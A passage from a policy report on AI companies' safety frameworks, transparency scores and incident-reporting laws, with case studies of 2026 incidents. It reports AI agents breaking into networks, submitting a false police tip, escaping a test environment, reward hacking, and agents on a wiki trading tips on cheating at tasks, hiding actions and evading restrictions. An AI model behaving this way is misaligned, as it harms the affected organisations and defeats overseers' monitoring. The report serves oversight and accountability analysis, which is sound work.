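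Much of the frameworks' weakness is in their wording. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps, including a pause in development, and don't make clear who makes the final decision. All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate. If a commitment permits whatever the company later decides, outsiders can't catch the company breaking it. Where developers can be fined for breaching their own frameworks, as they now can in California, cautious lawyers have another reason to keep the wording vague.

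Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, was an exception on one important point, because it included a pledge to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version added Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and periodic Risk Reports.

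Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one careful company stops alone, developers with weaker safeguards will continue and set the pace. It argues that the old pledge could therefore have made the world less safe, and that regular risk reports are a more realistic commitment. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers call the change a "moving goalpost" and want Anthropic to reverse it. They make the same criticism of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues had warned a few months earlier that if companies judge risk relative to competitors, they can all lower their standards together.

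Anthropic's argument about competitors may well be right, and a company that no longer intends to keep a promise should say so. But the change made Anthropic's commitment harder for outsiders to check. Under the old pledge, they could ask whether the safeguards were ready. The new condition depends on how large Anthropic's lead is, and nobody outside the leading companies knows what unreleased models its rivals have. The Risk Reports partly make up for this because they aren't tied to a launch, so they can cover models that only Anthropic's staff use, which launch-day cards handle badly. However, Anthropic writes the reports itself, so their value depends on how much it includes and who checks them. The Future of Life Institute still gave Anthropic the highest grade for safety frameworks after the change, a B−, and mentioned its commitments to third-party audits.

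### Counting what companies publish

Several research groups have tried to score these documents. Wan and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt, now in its third edition. They use 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model itself, including its risks, and 36 on its distribution and use. They asked 23 companies to fill in a report. Seven did, half as many as the year before, and the team compiled reports for six others from public documents. Two people scored every item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then object, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

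The mean score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney, a maker of image models, each got 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral, a French developer, fell from 55 to 18.

The scores behind those falls are not directly comparable, because Wan and colleagues rewrote the test between the two editions. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and they made some of the others stricter. A company could earn a point in 2024 with a vague description of what its model does, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Mistral also submitted no report in 2025, so part of its drop may reflect information it would have disclosed in one. Meta did submit a report and still lost 29 points, which makes its decline more convincing. The clearest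 evidence of backsliding comes from single items. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model and the resulting carbon emissions, but in 2025 it did not, even though its total score was among the highest.

Wan and colleagues also report that companies disclose less about risks (an average score of 32%) than about capabilities (40%). This gap is weaker than it looks, because the 13 companies together earned 21 points in each category, and the averages differ only because risks had five indicators and capabilities had four. Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher on risks (60%) than on capabilities (25%). Two individual indicators give a better comparison. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their model for risks before release and published the results with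 it. Only three published any evidence that their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to marketing and the fear of lawsuits.

The index gives some support to a prediction from the economics of disclosure, that companies will be more open when their customers stand to lose from a failure. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of the model's risk when they build it into their own products. But Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored 39, and four companies are too few to be strong evidence. The five big developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

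Model scores also don't cover the products that companies build on the models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents, such as coding assistants and web browsers that shop or fill in forms for the user. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the team filled in 1,350 fields using public information and correspondence with developers, up to the end of 2025. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and provided no data from third-party tests for 23.

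Leon Staufer, who led the work, says that even when a developer has tested the underlying model, an agent's tools, memory and planning produce behaviour that the test won't show. A browser agent that falls for malicious instructions on a web page may spend the user's money, whereas a chatbot would give a bad answer. Browser agents had the most missing information, with 64% of their safety fields empty. Overall, the team found no public information for only 198 of the 1,350 fields, about 15%, and these gaps were concentrated in safety and in how the agents deal with the rest of the web.

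The Future of Life Institute grades companies instead of counting items. For its Summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, grouped it under 37 indicators, and sent it to seven outside experts. The experts graded each company from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
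| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D |
| xAI | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | D− |

The ten "information sharing" indicators measure more than openness. They include incident reporting and the publication of system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives its model. They also include a company's stance on AI regulation, whether it answered the institute's own survey, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company could therefore publish all its test results and still lose marks for its policy positions.

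### How far to trust the scores

A point in the transparency index means that a company published something on a topic, not that the information was true or useful. Wan and colleagues generally give the point even when a company discloses only that a contract forbids it to answer, as long as it is clear about the contract. Publishing terms of use earns one point, the same as testing for risks before release and reporting the results. IBM's score of 95 shows impressive openness, but it doesn't measure whether IBM's model is safer than one from Anthropic, which scored 46.

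Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own work. They scored whether a commitment was in writing, not its quality or whether the company kept it. A company could improve its score by writing a better document and changing nothing else. It could also be more careful in practice than its framework requires.

Raters also disagree, partly because they measure different things. Google outscored OpenAI on the transparency index, 41 to 35, but the Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI higher. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download, placed in the middle group on the transparency index but failed the institute's assessment. The index gives credit for technical detail about how a company built its model, and DeepSeek publishes a fair amount of that. The institute's experts looked for a safety framework and found none. The experts also chose their own weights,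 and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the seven experts differed. Anthropic scored higher than the other frontier developers in all three assessments, and that agreement is more informative than its exact score in any of them.

Mistral told the news agency AFP that the institute's framework did not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that users can download and change, so it has less control over what happens afterwards than a company that runs its model on its own servers. The objection therefore has some force for indicators about monitoring users, but very little for dangerous-capability tests, which matter more when a release can't be taken back. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that his staff had contacted Mistral "many,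 many times" and that it never answered the survey. Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer it either.

The companies that turned down Wan and colleagues gave various reasons. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that serves businesses, although such companies took the top three places in the index.

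Outsiders can also test the models themselves instead of relying on companies' documents. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a public tracker in late 2026 that compares models on 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of *reward hacking* (exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task), at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. But two other Google models were the most resistant to malicious instructions hidden in material they had to read, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts less than 3% of the time. Even when models are tested directly, a company's ranking depends on which test is used and which of its models are included.

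## What the law requires companies to report

AI developers can now be fined for failing to produce a required risk report. Three American states have passed laws for the companies that train the most powerful models: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. In the EU, the AI Act is binding, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out a detailed way for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) to comply with it.

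The table compares their rules on reporting incidents.

| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for incident reports |
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | As California | As California |
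| Trigger | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breach, death, or other serious harm | Death, injury or catastrophe linked to a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | As California | As California |
| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | As New York |
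| Recipient | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| What the public sees | No duty to publish incident reports | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York |

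### What counts as an incident in the three states

The state laws share one definition, almost word for word. A developer has to report a *critical safety incident*, which means any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
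- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to draw out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft.

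These thresholds are high. If a thief copied a leading model's weights and nobody was harmed, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident in any of the three states. The European code would require a report within five days. Only the states' deception trigger can apply when nobody is harmed, and the developer's own staff would first have to conclude that the model was deceiving them and that this made a catastrophe materially more likely.

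The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company could argue that it discovered nothing until its investigation ended. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A company there couldn't postpone the deadline by "validating and investigating the facts", which was OpenAI's explanation for its delay over Medicare. But the shorter deadline would probably not have applied to that breach, because it involved no death, injury or billion-dollar loss.

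All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so a journalist or an injured person can't get a report by requesting it from the agency that received it. The agencies may pass reports on to other parts of government.

The penalties also exempt some companies that have to report. Every developer above the computing threshold must report incidents, but the fines apply only to "large" developers, those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year together with their affiliates. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law but face no fine. California's maximum fine of $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million line, and a smaller share for larger companies.

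### What developers must publish or file without an incident

SB 53 also turns much of the voluntary practice of 2023 and 2024 into law. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer can put these summaries in a system card, but must publish them before the model or at the same time, which closes the loophole that Google used with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

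Developers may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full version for five years, which lets a regulator check later whether the reason was genuine.

SB 53 has a separate duty for internal models, such as the one behind the Medicare breach. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies, the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. A company that never made an assessment would have nothing to summarise, which would reward companies for deliberately not assessing the risk. The legislature partly dealt with this by requiring every framework to describe how the company assesses and manages those internal risks.

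SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The rule covers blog posts and interviews as well as official filings. It comes closest to a ban on concealment, but a company that says nothing about a risk may not have broken it.

New York and Illinois copied most of these duties. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York's new office has more influence than its Californian counterpart. Developers need its agreement to use an alternative schedule for the internal-use summaries, and it can write further reporting rules, including on what developers must provide after an incident.

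Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and companies must report incidents starting on 1 January 2027, according to Carahsoft, a supplier of technology to governments. The requirement to publish a safety framework starts a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028.

### How the European code differs

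The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The code also sets a lower threshold for incident reports, requiring them for a single death or for a serious cybersecurity breach, even if the breach hurts nobody. A developer must report if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, and the deadline runs from when it becomes aware of the model's involvement.

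The first report must give the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. If the incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days of the resolution. A company therefore can't use an unfinished investigation to justify missing the first deadline, although the code allows for "exceptional circumstances".

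Companies that follow the code must also look for incidents in police reports, news coverage, social media and research papers, and tell users how to report them. Having to search makes it harder for developers to stay deliberately ignorant of incidents, because they can't just wait for victims to get in touch. The American laws don't spell out a comparable duty to search.

The code is vaguer about which incidents are serious enough to report. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves open, which gives companies some leeway. Developers don't have to report a near miss on its own, and they include patterns of near misses only when they report a serious incident that seems connected to them.

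Signing the code is optional, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but a company that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. The fines in the table are for breaches of the act and, unlike the American fines, increase with the company's size.

The Commission has tried to reassure companies that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm compares this to European data-protection law, under which reporting a breach to the authorities doesn't automatically lead to a sanction. The firm is less sure that the principle will hold in practice, and a regulator's assurance can't stop an injured person from suing.

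### General American law and the bills before Congress

The United States has no federal equivalent. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) surveyed American law in mid-September and found that developers have no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Older laws cover some consequences of an incident.

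All 50 states require companies to tell people when a security breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and some also require notice to a regulator. Federal rules add duties in sectors such as health care and finance. These laws apply whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent, because they concern the data and the people it describes. The duty to report falls on the company that suffers the breach. If a developer's agent broke into a hospital, the hospital would have to notify its patients, even though only the developer might know exactly what the agent read.

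The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against deceptive business practices. Merken and Scarcella give the examples of hiding known security weaknesses and making inaccurate claims about safeguards. This gives the public some protection against misleading system cards and advertisements. But the FTC usually acts after the event, and its general power over deception doesn't set a deadline for developers to report a break-in.

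The Justice Department could also try to prosecute a company under existing fraud, securities and computer crime laws, arguing that the company had recklessly or knowingly allowed its AI system to commit an offence. Such a prosecution might reveal internal records, but it would do little to warn people during an incident.

In September Congress was considering a bill that would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it caused harm. It was also considering a Senate proposal that would create a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and let the commerce secretary ask companies for evidence that they were taking precautions.

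The reporting bill would address the gap more directly than a duty of care. A duty of care could still improve disclosure indirectly, because a company would need records to show that it had been careful, and it would have less evidence if it avoided testing.

### How binding is "not optional"?

In October 2026, after Anthropic reported that its models had made fraudulent use of government systems, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that notifying the government of AI incidents was "not optional". The administration called disclosing and fixing incidents "a critical national security obligation", as quoted in WBUR's *Why did an Anthropic AI model file a fake homicide report?* (2026).

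The statement set no penalty, although its wording sounds like law. A president can instruct federal agencies but generally needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to impose a new duty on private companies. A few weeks earlier, Merken and Scarcella had found no general federal reporting duty. Unless the administration can point to a statute that covers the incident, a company that ignored the statement would not have broken a rule that carries a fine.

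The government can still put pressure on a company. It buys AI services and could require notification in its contracts, which a court would enforce. A company that publicly promised to comply and then hid an incident might also face FTC action for deceiving its customers. Few developers would want to antagonise a government that may soon regulate them. These are good reasons to expect some compliance, especially for incidents that involve federal systems, but a private company harmed by an incident would still have no right to be told about it.

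State law can make federal guidance binding. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident rules if the federal reporting standards are at least roughly as strict. If a developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard instead, failing to meet that standard violates SB 53. New York and Illinois have similar provisions.

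California could therefore penalize a developer for not following federal guidance that carries no penalty of its own. The guidance would have to set definite reporting standards, and a general statement that notification is "not optional" doesn't do that. The developer would also have to opt in.

### Two incidents worked through

Two hypothetical incidents happen in 2027, when all four regimes are in force. In the first, a developer's agents find an abandoned website and fill it with thousands of messages, as OpenAI's agents did on a dormant German-language wiki. The wiki was open to anyone, and the agents caused no measurable damage. In the second, agents break into a company's network without being told to and read its customers' private records, but nobody is injured and the company keeps running.

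| Rule | Messages on a dormant website | Break-in and private data |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Probably no report | First report within 5 days |
| California, New York and Illinois AI laws | No report, unless the deception trigger applies | No report, unless the deception trigger applies |
| State breach-notification laws | No notice | The hacked company notifies customers if the data are of a protected kind |
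| Federal securities rules | No report | A listed company reports if it finds the incident material |
| FTC rules on deception | Relevant only if the developer misled consumers | Relevant only if the developer misled consumers |

Almost none of the rules cover the website. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concluded that the real wiki did not fit cleanly into any of the European categories either. OpenAI had defended its silence by saying that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had signed the European code, which sets reporting deadlines, but agreed that the code does not cover misalignment that involves no security breach or measurable harm.

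The answer could change if the agents had been using the website to coordinate where their developer couldn't see them, because that might count as using deceptive techniques to get around monitoring. The developer would still have to judge whether the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and two honest safety teams could easily disagree. Outsiders who found the messages would not have the agents' internal logs, which would probably be the best evidence.

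The break-in is a much easier case in Europe. If the breach is serious and the developer learns on 1 March 2027 that its model was involved, it must file its first report by 6 March. If the incident is still unresolved, the developer must send an update within four weeks of that report. If the agents had seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power company's operations, the first report would have been due by 3 March.

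American state AI laws would probably not require a report of the same break-in. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes an autonomous cyberattack only if it could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. California officials considered the real break-in at Hugging Face to be below the state's threshold.

New York's much shorter deadline adds little for this kind of event, because the deadlines in New York, Illinois and California start only if there is a casualty or the deception trigger is met. If the agents had also caused someone's death, and the developer had understood the facts on 1 March, it would have had until 4 March to report in New York and Illinois and until 16 March in California.

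The customers would depend on the hacked company to notify them. It would have to write to them if the records contained personal information that state law protects, but it might not tell them anything if the agents had read only business plans or source code. None of the AI laws in the table gives the hacked company itself a right to be notified by the developer.

### Enforcement so far

The developer is the first to decide whether an incident is reportable. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet the Californian and European rules, staff follow an internal response plan to sort and investigate possible incidents, then assess whether the law requires a report. The plan covers more kinds of incident than the law does. OpenAI should therefore have records of events that it decided not to report, and an attorney general with the power to demand documents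 could examine those decisions.

In an early accusation under SB 53, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI denied any violation. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

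The High rating is documented, but the violation is only alleged and depends on how one reads OpenAI's own text. The Midas Project couldn't sue under SB 53 because only the attorney general can seek the penalty in court.

OpenAI now names the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. It keeps its older Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach to severe risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. If OpenAI breaks a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it may therefore not violate its duty to follow the framework it names under SB 53. A misleading public statement about that promise could still be illegal.

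The Next Web reported that 15 states had demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face break-in be preserved, and that California's attorney general was reportedly investigating. Even if OpenAI did not have to report the incident, an attorney general can examine whether it complied with computer-crime and consumer protection law, or whether it followed its framework. An investigation doesn't establish that OpenAI broke any of these rules.

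In Europe, the rules applied to developers for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to request information, demand access to a model and order a recall. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, a few weeks before those powers began, but OpenAI still notified the European authorities. The notice was confidential, so outsiders can't check whether it met the five-day deadline or contained everything the code requires.

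## How incidents become public, and how long it takes

Outsiders can date most steps in the disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion, but they can't check when OpenAI notified the European authorities. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the intruding agent took between 9 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI announced five days later, on 21 July, that its own models were responsible.

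### From event to publication

An incident can go through seven steps on its way to the public. A model does something (the event), somebody notices (detection), and somebody works out whose model it was (attribution). Staff at the company pass the case to people with the authority to act on it (internal escalation). The company then tells the people or organisations affected, tells governments, and publishes an account. The order varies, and companies sometimes skip steps.

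OpenAI's incident plan allows for detection by automated monitoring, employees and user feedback, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Several of the 2026 cases came to light more slowly, when staff reviewed old records. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed past activity and found the Medicare breach. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs before it announced that its models had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

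A developer can often search its own logs to find out whether its AI was responsible for an incident. Outsiders have to infer this, which can leave a victim not knowing which developer to ask. After AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research lab Transluce noted that their tactics resembled those of agents it had linked to OpenAI, but it did not "confidently attribute" the attempts to the company.

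Internal escalation leaves the fewest public traces. In the Medicare case, outsiders learned only through documents that became public later that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. In most of the other cases, nobody outside the company can say who knew about the incident or when they passed it on.

### The main cases of 2026

The lag in the table is the time from the first event to the earliest dated notice to an outsider, or to publication if that came first. Where only the month of an event is public, the table gives the lag as a range.

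| Case and developer | Event | Developer found it | Notice to those affected and to governments | First public account | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9–13 July | By 21 July | Hugging Face noticed it itself; EU notified, date unclear | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 7 |
| DseWiki (OpenAI) | From late May | Weeks before 4 September, according to unnamed sources | EU notified by 7 September | 4 September, by researchers and Reuters | About 100 |
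| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September | 84 |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April to July | By 27 July | 27 July | 30 July, by Anthropic | 88–117 for the earliest |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Unclear | Unclear | 18 September, by Google after a press inquiry | 110–140 |
| One company (Meta) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August, by Meta | Unclear |
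| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | Late September | By 9 October | 9 October, by Anthropic | 131–161 for those in May |
| Homicide tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October, by Philadelphia police | 81 |

Some of these dates are better supported than others. The Philadelphia police published theirs. The exact day of the Medicare breach and the day Anthropic told the three organisations come from Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), which reposted a timeline by the financial blog ZeroHedge. The Indian Express reports only that Meta disclosed its incident months after it happened.

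The incidents that Anthropic and Meta announced in July and August happened during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave the models access. Anthropic later found a fourth case of its own, from January, that was not in its first announcement. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, also during a cybersecurity test.

Anthropic's report of 9 October covered milder behaviour. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* lists exploiting basic software flaws, submitting forms the model should not have submitted, and bypassing restrictions on public data. Anthropic said these cases had minimal real-world impact. It did not name the organisations, at the request of some of them, but a State Department spokesman confirmed the 20 visa applications.

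OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau, among others, according to the Russian-language outlet The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

### Late detection and later silence

A long lag can mean that a company didn't know about an incident or that it knew and said nothing. The lag over the homicide tip was mostly of the first kind. Anthropic had set its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. The model's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as saying that they "did not rule out form submissions". On a police page about an unsolved killing,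 the model claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

Anthropic found the false homicide tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told Philadelphia police nine days later, according to a police statement quoted in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anthropic says it notified them a day later than that, on 8 October, once it had finished a technical review. On either date, close to 90% of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. The police published the news before Anthropic's own report, and said they were going first for transparency.

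In the Medicare case, by contrast, OpenAI took at most 55 days to find the breach and then at least 29 more to tell Australia. The exact split is uncertain because the security team may have known about the breach before 12 August. If it did, OpenAI found the breach sooner and waited longer to tell Australia.

The visa applications look more like the homicide tip. Anthropic took about four months to find those from May, then briefed the White House within three weeks. Nobody outside Google can tell how much of its delay came before it detected the break-ins and how much came after. If it learnt of them in May, it stayed silent for more than 100 days, but if it learnt in September, it had a monitoring problem. The Wall Street Journal inquired before Google disclosed the break-ins, but that doesn't prove that Google would otherwise have said nothing.

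According to Freedom Bunker, most of the incidents in Anthropic's October report happened in tests that deliberately use the live internet. Anthropic therefore had good reason to check what its models were sending to other people's websites, and it would be too generous to call the late detection bad luck. Nothing public suggests that it avoided looking. A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would not have shortened the 72 days before detection.

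Two faster cases suggest that much of the lag is avoidable. According to Freedom Bunker's timeline, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests between 25 and 28 July and reported them on 4 August. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got out of its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's lawsuit against the company, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. OpenAI disclosed the incident by 26 September. In both cases someone was watching as the incident happened. By September OpenAI was also under far more scrutiny than in June, which may have helped speed up its disclosure.

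### The DseWiki case

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In late May 2026, AI agents began filling it with messages, and they continued for about two months. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* reports more than 15,000 edits, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts. Some of the agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher". They seemed to be working on the sort of technical problems AI companies use to evaluate models, and they exchanged tips on cheating at the tasks, hiding their actions and getting around OpenAI's restrictions.

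Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the messages in late August while searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agents. Stan (2026) reports in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that nobody had tipped them off. Reuters reported their findings on 4 September. OpenAI told Reuters that it had not reviewed the report because the researchers had not shared it in advance, and that it would take "any necessary next steps" once it had. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards and that it had not disclosed this.

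Reuters' unnamed sources said OpenAI had already known for weeks. *OpenAI acknowledges agents' misuse of German wiki* (The Business Times, 2026) recounts Reuters' report that officials kept the matter quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of Hugging Face. If so, OpenAI knew about the wiki when it first answered Reuters. That answer was about the researchers' report and may have been accurate, but a reader would hardly have guessed from it that OpenAI knew about the incident.

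Reuters' sources also said that some OpenAI employees wanted to investigate the wiki more closely and met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026) adds that employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI replied that claims its legal team "discouraged investigation of the incident are false".

That denial is specific and deserves some weight, but it covers only the lawyers, not the claims that executives wanted silence and that officials had known for weeks. In its statement of 5 September, OpenAI didn't say when it had learnt of the incident. It has admitted that it failed to disclose the incident, but the claims about how long it stayed silent and about internal resistance rest on anonymous sources.

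On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but it would not say when. If OpenAI filed the report in August, it told a regulator while keeping the public uninformed. If it filed after 4 September, the regulator may have learnt of the incident from the press, as the public did.

After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer their questions. Whether that matters depends on when OpenAI learnt of the wiki, which is unknown and may have been after it received the letter. Even if OpenAI already knew, refusing to answer is less serious than answering falsely, which nobody has alleged it did.

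OpenAI pointed to the lack of a reporting standard, but also said it saw the wiki as an example of misalignment, similar to others it had already disclosed. It had been treating misalignment largely as a research matter. Companies report research findings when they are ready, as general tendencies of a model, and nobody expects a notice within days. OpenAI conceded that this was no longer enough. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes it as saying that companies now need standards for sharing incidents, "not just misalignment properties of our models".

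The explanation fits OpenAI's earlier behaviour. In July, about two months after announcing that an internal model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, the company published an account of unwanted behaviour by the same model, which it would not have done if it wanted to hide misalignment altogether. thezvi discussed the account in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*.

Stan objects that OpenAI disclosed categories of risk but withheld specific incidents. For example, it had disclosed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes tries to evade oversight. That warning helps someone deciding whether to buy the model, but it doesn't tell a website's owner that OpenAI's agents have been using the site for two months. The wiki belonged to someone else, so it is hard to see the incident as purely a research matter.

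On the public evidence, this was a delay of unknown length. An accusation of concealment would be hard to support without a clear duty to report the wiki or proof of what OpenAI knew in August.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

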